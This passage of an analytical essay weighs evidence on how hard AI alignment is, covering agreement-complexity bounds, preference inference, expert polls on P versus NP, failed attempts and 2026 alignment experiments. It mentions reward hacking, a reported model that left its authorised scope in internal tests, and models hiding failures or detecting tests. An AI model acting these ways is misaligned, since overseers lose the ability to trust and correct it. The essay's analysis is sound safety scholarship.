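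A stronger lower bound, Ω(M N² (Dν + log(1/ε))), does grow with D. Here ν, a number between 0 and 1, is the least amount by which the agents' priors differ. The bound requires that the agents first settle on a common prior, and that no single bit changes the relative likelihood of two states by more than a fixed factor β. The proof arranges the states in a chain. With D = 1,000 and ν = 0.1, Alice considers each state about 1.105 times as likely as the one before it, and Rob the reverse. For Alice the last state is about 10⁴³ times as likely as the first, so the two priors hardly overlap even though ν is small. If a bit can shift these odds by at most a factor of three, bringing the two agents together takes about 91 bits.

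Nayebi considers the limit on each bit mild, because people usually change their minds gradually. But the limit rules out statements such as "my number is above 512", which are certain in some states and impossible in others. The coordinator's protocol consists entirely of such statements, so the bound doesn't apply to it.

### Rare states and reward hacking

Nayebi then considers agents with limited computing power, who estimate each other's beliefs by drawing samples. For two such agents who share a prior, with one objective and very loose tolerances of ½, Nayebi calculates about 10^(10^13.28) calls to basic subroutines and compares this with the number of atoms in the universe. But this figure is an upper bound for one protocol. It shows that the protocol's guarantee is useless, and some other protocol might need only a few calls. The preprint gave the same figure for D = 1, where there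 is only one possible state and so nothing to disagree about, but the published version omits that detail.

Sampling has a lower bound too. If two agents' priors differ only on a state with probability about ν, they need on the order of 1/ν samples to detect the difference. For a one-in-a-million event, that is about a million samples. Nayebi chooses ν = e⁻ᴰ, which makes the required number of samples exponential in D, the number of states. But the exponential comes from this choice of ν, since a world with only two states can also contain an extremely rare one.

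From this result the published version concludes that "reward hacking is globally inevitable". Reward hacking means that a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. The July 2025 preprint contains the same lower bound but does not draw this conclusion. (Its abstract made a different strong claim, that encoding all human values "inevitably leads to misalignment", which the published abstract replaces with "inherently intractable".)

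The theorem does not by itself establish that reward hacking is inevitable, because its agents only compare beliefs and never try to earn a reward. A state with probability e⁻¹⁰⁰ is too unlikely to come up by chance, but it becomes dangerous if a system searching for high scores steers towards it. Whether a particular system would do so depends on its design and training. The theorem does show that random sampling will not find such states beforehand. Nayebi recommends that developers focus tests on the situations that matter most for safety, which is good advice whether or not reward hacking is inevitable.

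### Does alignment require agreement?

Nayebi's criterion requires every two agents, including every two people, to agree on every objective. People disagree about many things and still live under the same laws. An AI system could likewise follow a vote, keep to limits that almost everyone accepts, or do what its user asks within those limits. It also doesn't need to know in advance what Alice wants in a million situations if it can ask her when one of them comes up. Each of these approaches makes the task smaller than the one in the theorem.

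Agreement would not be enough for alignment either, because Rob could estimate Alice's scores perfectly and still pursue something else. The model does not represent agents pursuing goals, and it assumes that they do not lie.

For these reasons, the argument from ideal conditions to real ones fails. Real agents would find Nayebi's problem harder than ideal agents do, but developers can align a system without solving that problem. If we leave aside the factor N², the theorem rules out only transferring a lot of independent information about values in a few bits.

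Nayebi's reading is fairly close to this, and he calls it "cautious optimism". He thinks alignment is tractable if people restrict the objectives and use structure, and he suggests compressing objectives, delegating some and revealing others gradually. In follow-up work he proposes a small set of values for corrigibility, which means that a system lets people correct it or shut it down.

### Preferences and errors

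Nayebi's agents know what a message means, because each knows what the others would have sent in every state. Human choices are harder to interpret, since people make mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that an observer cannot use behaviour alone to separate what a person wants from the errors they make in pursuing it.

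They describe a person by two things. A reward function R gives every action in every situation a score for how much the person wants it. A planner turns a reward function into behaviour, and any errors of reasoning belong to the planner. An observer sees only the behaviour. Suppose Alice always chooses tea over coffee. All of these explanations fit:

| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Choice |
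|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Tea |
| Anti-rational: picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Tea |
| Indifferent: picks tea whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Tea |

The first two rows work for any reward function R, because the action that scores highest under R scores lowest under −R. A rational planner with R and an anti-rational planner with −R therefore act identically in every situation, including ones nobody has tried yet. Asking Alice what she likes doesn't help, because speaking is also behaviour, and the anti-rational Alice will say she likes tea whenever the rational one does.

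More data cannot settle what Alice wants. A system that adopted −R when she wants R would still bring her coffee every day, but in every other situation it would choose what she wants least.

### Why simplicity does not help

The anti-rational Alice can be described almost as briefly as the rational one, so the usual scientific practice of choosing the simplest explanation that fits the data does little to rule her out, even though she sounds much more complicated. Turning a program for the rational Alice into one for the anti-rational Alice takes one changed word, to pick the minimum instead of the maximum, and one minus sign, to turn R into −R.

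The theorem also shows that some trivial explanations of Alice's behaviour are within a small constant of the length of the shortest possible explanation. A program can compute her behaviour from any planner and reward function that fit it, so the shortest description of her behaviour is at most slightly longer than theirs. Conversely, we can turn a description of her behaviour into a planner and a reward function while adding almost no length. One way is to give reward 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, and treat her as perfectly rational. Another is to use the indifferent planner in the last row of the table.

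The true explanation may well be longer than the trivial one. If Alice intends to go to bed early but keeps staying up, the true explanation has to include both her wish for sleep and the weakness that keeps her from acting on it, while the trivial one only has to include that she stays up. An observer who prefers simpler explanations would therefore conclude that she never makes mistakes.

### What modest assumptions can do

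Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs some assumptions about which behaviour counts as an error, and that these cannot come from observation alone. They also say that simple assumptions might be enough.

In a common model of imperfect choice, Alice picks tea with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)), where Δ is how much more she wants tea than coffee and β is how reliably she acts on what she wants. If she picks tea 90% of the time, then βΔ = ln 9, or about 2.2. Both Δ = 2.2 with β = 1 and Δ = −2.2 with β = −1 fit this, and the second is the anti-rational Alice again.

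If we assume only that β is positive, so that people choose what they want more often than not, she must prefer tea. If we also assume that β is the same for different choices, we can compare how strong her preferences are. Suppose she picks a window seat over an aisle seat 99% of the time. Then βΔ is about 4.6, so her preference for the window seat is roughly twice as strong as her preference for tea. The overall scale remains unknown, but it doesn't affect which option she prefers.

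People learn each other's preferences well enough every day from what they say and do, as when they guess what a friend wants for a birthday. They rely on assumptions like these, without which the theorem shows that such learning would be impossible. The result is unconditional, and no amount of data or computing power gets around it, but it covers only methods that assume nothing about how people reason, and developers can choose methods that do make such assumptions.

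The harder problem is choosing assumptions that are accurate enough. The assumption that β is the same everywhere fails if Alice chooses her seat carefully and her drink while half asleep. The assumption that β is positive fails if she reliably does something she regrets, such as smoking. Her behaviour suggests that she wants to smoke, but on New Year's Day she says she wants to stop. Deciding which is her real preference is partly a judgement about values, and two people who know everything about her behaviour can disagree about it.

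## What failed attempts, experiments and expert opinion show

People act on many claims of hardness that nobody has proved. Banks rely on factoring being hard, and programmers who learn that a problem is NP-complete usually stop looking for a fast exact algorithm. Barak (2012), in *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity*, argues that waiting for a proof before taking a view is too sceptical for a science. He tends to agree with Aaronson's remark that scientists in other fields would by now have declared P ≠ NP a law of nature.

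### Three polls

William Gasarch of the University of Maryland has polled computer scientists about P versus NP three times. Gasarch (2002) described the first poll as an attempt at an "objective report on the subjective opinion of this era". Hemaspaandra and Gasarch, in *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100*, give the results of all three:

| Published | Answers | P ≠ NP | P = NP | Share for P ≠ NP among those who chose a side |
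|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 100 | 61 (61%) | 9 | 87% |
| 2012 | 152 | 126 (83%) | 12 | 91% |
| 2019 | 124 | 109 (88%) | 15 | 88% |

Much of the rise from 61% to 88% probably comes from how Gasarch asked the question rather than from growing confidence. In the first poll, people replied in their own words, and 22 said they didn't know. The third poll used an online form on which everyone picked a side. Among people who chose a side, the share for P ≠ NP has hardly changed.

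In the third poll, Gasarch counted separately the people he knew had thought seriously about the problem. Of these experts, 99% chose P ≠ NP, compared with 87% of the rest. The gap was much wider on whether P = BPP, that is, whether every problem a fast randomised program can solve also has a fast program that uses no randomness. On that question, 98% of the experts said yes, compared with 60% of the others. The experts know more, but they have also read the same papers and tried many of the same ideas, so their votes are far from independent.

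Experts' forecasts of when someone would settle P versus NP have done badly so far. In 2002, 17 of the 79 people who gave a date expected an answer before 2020. *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved* (Lipton, 2019) recalls a New Scientist article that extrapolated from other solved conjectures and gave a roughly 50% chance of a solution by 2024. Nobody can yet score the experts' answers on whether P equals NP.

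### The record of failed algorithms

The usual reason for believing P ≠ NP is that no one has found fast algorithms for problems such as satisfiability. Beame (2024) wrote in *CSE 599I Course Notes* that more than fifty years of effort had produced satisfiability algorithms that barely improved on brute force.

The failures also followed a pattern, with the algorithms' savings disappearing as clauses got longer. According to Williams's slides *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, the best algorithms for clauses of length k took about 2^(n − n/k) steps. With 100 variables, that is 2⁹⁰ for clauses of length ten and 2⁹⁹ for clauses of length 100. Williams told Peterman in an interview, *MIT Complexity Theorist*, that every known type of algorithm behaved this way. If the October refutation of ETH stands, this limit came from the methods, even though its appearance across several different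 methods suggested that it came from the problem.

Williams had suspected as much. He was one of the people best placed to find a faster algorithm that would refute SETH, and he told Peterman that he had been trying since early in graduate school. He said his attempts failed "in some completely catastrophic and ridiculous way". Several of them gave him algorithms for other problems, so he found it useful to keep believing that SETH was false.

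### Williams's dissent

Williams gave P ≠ NP a probability of 80%, raising it from about 75% after Aaronson objected. He argues that fast algorithms keep surprising people, while proven lower bounds nearly always confirm what everyone expected. His intuitions about what algorithms cannot do have been wrong so often that he no longer trusts them much.

Fortnow (2018), in *NP is Hard*, thought the figure should be close to 100%, not 80%. He objected that the argument from surprises leaves out all the theorems that turned out as expected, and compared it to expecting a lottery ticket to win because other people's tickets have won. He added that there had been no major surprise since the early 1990s, and that nobody had a non-trivial algorithm for general NP problems such as circuit satisfiability.

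The point about surprises is out of date. The refutations of 2026 fit Williams's pattern well, but the claimed lower bound for matrix multiplication doesn't, because many researchers had expected the opposite. The point about circuits still applies, because a circuit with n inputs and n² gates becomes a 3-SAT formula with more than n² variables. The October algorithms take longer on a formula of that length than it would take to try all 2ⁿ of the circuit's inputs.

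Williams departs further from the consensus on exponential time, giving only a 45% chance to NEXP ≠ EXP, the version of P ≠ NP in which both solving and checking may take exponential time. If P = NP then NEXP = EXP, so his estimates imply a 35% chance that P ≠ NP but NEXP = EXP. He reasons that the NEXP question amounts to asking how hard satisfiability is for formulas so regular that an exponentially shorter description generates them. Practical formulas are often regular too, and software often solves them quickly.

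He also gave an 80% chance to NEXP = coNEXP, which means that whenever yes answers have certificates that a program can check in exponential time, no answers have them too. Fortnow found this hard to fathom, but there is an argument for it. Suppose we know that exactly 700 of the 1,024 ten-bit inputs to a NEXP problem are yes inputs. We can then prove that a ten-bit input x is a no input by giving certificates for 700 others. For n-bit inputs, there are at most 2ⁿ certificates, which a program can check in exponential time. This proof requires knowing the number 700, which fits in a few bits, and Williams thinks a NEXP program might be able to work it out.

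### How much a failed attempt weighs

P ≠ NP is either true or false, so a probability for it describes what someone with limited computing power can infer. In *Bayesianism, frequentism, and the planted clique*, Barak wants a theory of this kind of inference, but Bayes' rule is enough for weighing failed attempts.

Let h be the probability that a problem is hard before an attempt to solve it, and let s be the chance that the attempt would succeed if the problem were easy. If the problem is hard, the attempt fails for certain. After a failure, the probability that the problem is hard is

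h / (h + (1 − h)(1 − s)).

If h is 50% and s is 90%, one failure raises the probability to 91%. With the same h, the probability rises to 53% if s is 10% and hardly changes if s is 0.1%. A failure is strong evidence only if the attempt would probably have worked on an easy problem.

Many failed attempts can together be strong evidence that a problem is hard, even if each had little chance of success. If 100 people each have an independent 1% chance of solving an easy problem, the chance that they all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, so their failure raises a 50% prior probability that the problem is hard to 73%. But researchers learn from each other, so their attempts aren't independent. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the easy solution needs an idea outside everyone's training, in which case they all fail. Then no number of failures can raise the probability that the problem is hard above 1/1.3,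 or 77%.

Failed attempts are weak evidence that a problem is hard if they had almost no chance of succeeding. Gerhard Woeginger kept a list of claimed solutions to P versus NP, which had 116 entries when he last updated it in September 2016. The blogger Ken (2020), in *our thoughts on pnp*, counted 62 for P = NP and 49 for P ≠ NP. The question is still open, so none of them convinced the field, but few people would change their minds about P versus NP because of these failures.

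Failed attempts to prove a claim also need careful interpretation. In 2019 Gasarch wondered whether slow progress on proving L = RL (roughly, that programs with very little memory gain nothing from one common kind of randomness) meant that it was false. OpenAI's release of October 2026 included a claimed proof of L = BPL, a stronger statement. If the proof is correct, L = RL is true, and the slow progress showed only that a proof was hard to find.

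### Probabilities since October 2026

Aaronson's revisions of his confidence in P ≠ NP, given earlier, are the clearest on record. His drop from 97% to 95% after the refutation of ETH lowered the odds from about 32:1 to 19:1, so he treated the refutation as about 1.7 times as likely if P = NP as if P ≠ NP.

That is a small shift for anyone who had trusted ETH. Suppose a person was 97% sure that P ≠ NP, and 90% sure that ETH would hold in that case. They would give a 3% chance to P = NP, which would make ETH false, and a 9.7% chance to P ≠ NP with ETH false. If they learned only that ETH is false, their confidence in P ≠ NP should drop to 9.7/12.7, or about 76%.

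A smaller shift is defensible for two reasons. The person may have doubted ETH already. We also have the algorithms themselves, whose exponent is only slightly below n at any realistic size, and people might be about as likely to find such algorithms whether or not P = NP.

Twyman's *Another AI Breakthrough* includes a summary written by Claude. According to the summary, Williams said after the refutation that computer scientists should give more weight to P = NP, while Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thought that P still probably differs from NP. The summary is second-hand and gives no numbers. If it reports Williams correctly, his advice makes most sense for people who had believed ETH.

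### One attempt at each of 4,000 problems

OpenAI's October release came from the largest recorded set of attempts on open problems. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports 372 groups of results from about 4,000 problems, or a little over 9%. Some are partial progress rather than full solutions. Nearly all came from one agent answering one prompt. The successes took about three hours of computing on average, which excludes time spent on problems the model failed to solve.

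Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* notes that OpenAI did not release the prompts or the computing time for individual problems. It quotes the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who would treat the single-agent claims as unverified until other people can use the model and replicate the results.

Aaronson assumed that the company had also tried P ≠ NP, P = BPP and NEXP ⊄ P/poly, because they were absent from the release. This is a reasonable guess, but they could be absent for other reasons. Cryptography was missing too, and his sources told him that the companies were only then starting to investigate it, discreetly.

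Suppose the model did try once to prove P ≠ NP. If we start with a 97% probability that P ≠ NP and give the model a 10% chance of finding a proof if one exists, its failure lowers the probability to 96.7%. But 10% is roughly the average over all 4,000 problems, and the barrier theorems suggest that this one is much harder than average. If the chance is one in a thousand instead, the probability stays at 97.0%. If the model was also free to look for a fast algorithm, its failure to find one raises the probability slightly.

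The attempt is stronger evidence about how hard the proof is to find. If the model would have found a routine proof 90% of the time, one failure cuts the odds that such a proof exists by a factor of ten. It is only weak evidence about what a longer effort would find. For the Navier–Stokes problem, OpenAI used a large swarm of agents and reportedly spent millions of dollars on computing. The October 6 release included neither the refutation of ETH nor a proof of VP ≠ VNP, but OpenAI announced both within seven weeks. Whether the model had tried and failed at either in October is not public, but their absence from the release was not a sign of lasting difficulty.

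### Experiments on alignment

Alignment has no Gasarch poll and no fifty-year record, but companies have tried many methods on real systems. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) explains what is at stake in interpreting the results. In its optimistic scenario, existing techniques are largely sufficient. In its pessimistic scenario, the safety of very capable AI is essentially unsolvable, and Anthropic's job would be to gather evidence that safety techniques cannot prevent a catastrophe and to warn everyone else. It also cautions that signs of the pessimistic scenario may be sudden and hard to spot, because the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist.

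This caution means that success with current systems may be nearly as likely in the pessimistic case as in the others. In August 2026 Anthropic reported a study in which automated AI researchers mitigated all ten of their target failures. Suppose, using invented numbers, that we gave the pessimistic case a 20% probability before the study, and that such a result has a 90% chance if alignment is solvable. If the result has a 10% chance in the pessimistic case, the study should lower our 20% to about 3%. If it has an 80% chance, the study should lower our 20% only to about 18%. People who disagree about what the study means probably disagree about how likely its result was in the pessimistic case, which the study cannot measure.

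Ten successes out of ten is also a small sample. If researchers could mitigate only 74% of all alignment failures, they would still succeed on all ten in a random draw about 5% of the time. The ten cannot have been a random draw, because researchers must find a failure and be able to measure it before they can count it as mitigated. That excludes any failure that a model successfully hides from its testers. Mitigating a failure can also mean making it rarer without removing it.

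The other piece of evidence points the opposite way. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised. This shows that the methods OpenAI used on that model, in the time it had, were not good enough. Such a failure would be unsurprising if alignment were solvable but the work were unfinished. If we give the failure a 60% chance in that case and a 90% chance in the pessimistic case, the probability of the pessimistic case rises from 20% to 27%. The tests did catch the problem before release, which is some evidence that people can still detect failures of this kind.

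### From tried methods to untried ones

Suppose someone in the early days of computing had tested a thousand sorting programs, all of which worked by comparing items. The results would have suggested that sorting always takes at least on the order of n log n steps. They would have been misleading because they left out radix sort, which can be faster because it does not compare items. Unlike such tests, the decision-tree proof covers every comparison method, including those nobody has written, and makes clear that it applies only to comparison methods.

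Failed alignment methods are a list of this kind. We can infer from them that untried methods will also fail only if we judge that the untried methods resemble the tested ones. That judgement is more reasonable when the failed methods differ a lot from each other. If ten teams fail with variants of the same training procedure, their results are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. Failures across training, monitoring and methods that inspect a model's internal workings would be harder to attribute to a shared blind spot.

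One correct fast algorithm shows that a problem can be solved quickly on every input, so a success in mathematics needs no such judgement. A success in alignment does need it, because the systems keep changing. A method that kept one model within its authorised scope during tests might still fail on a more capable successor that can tell when people are testing it.
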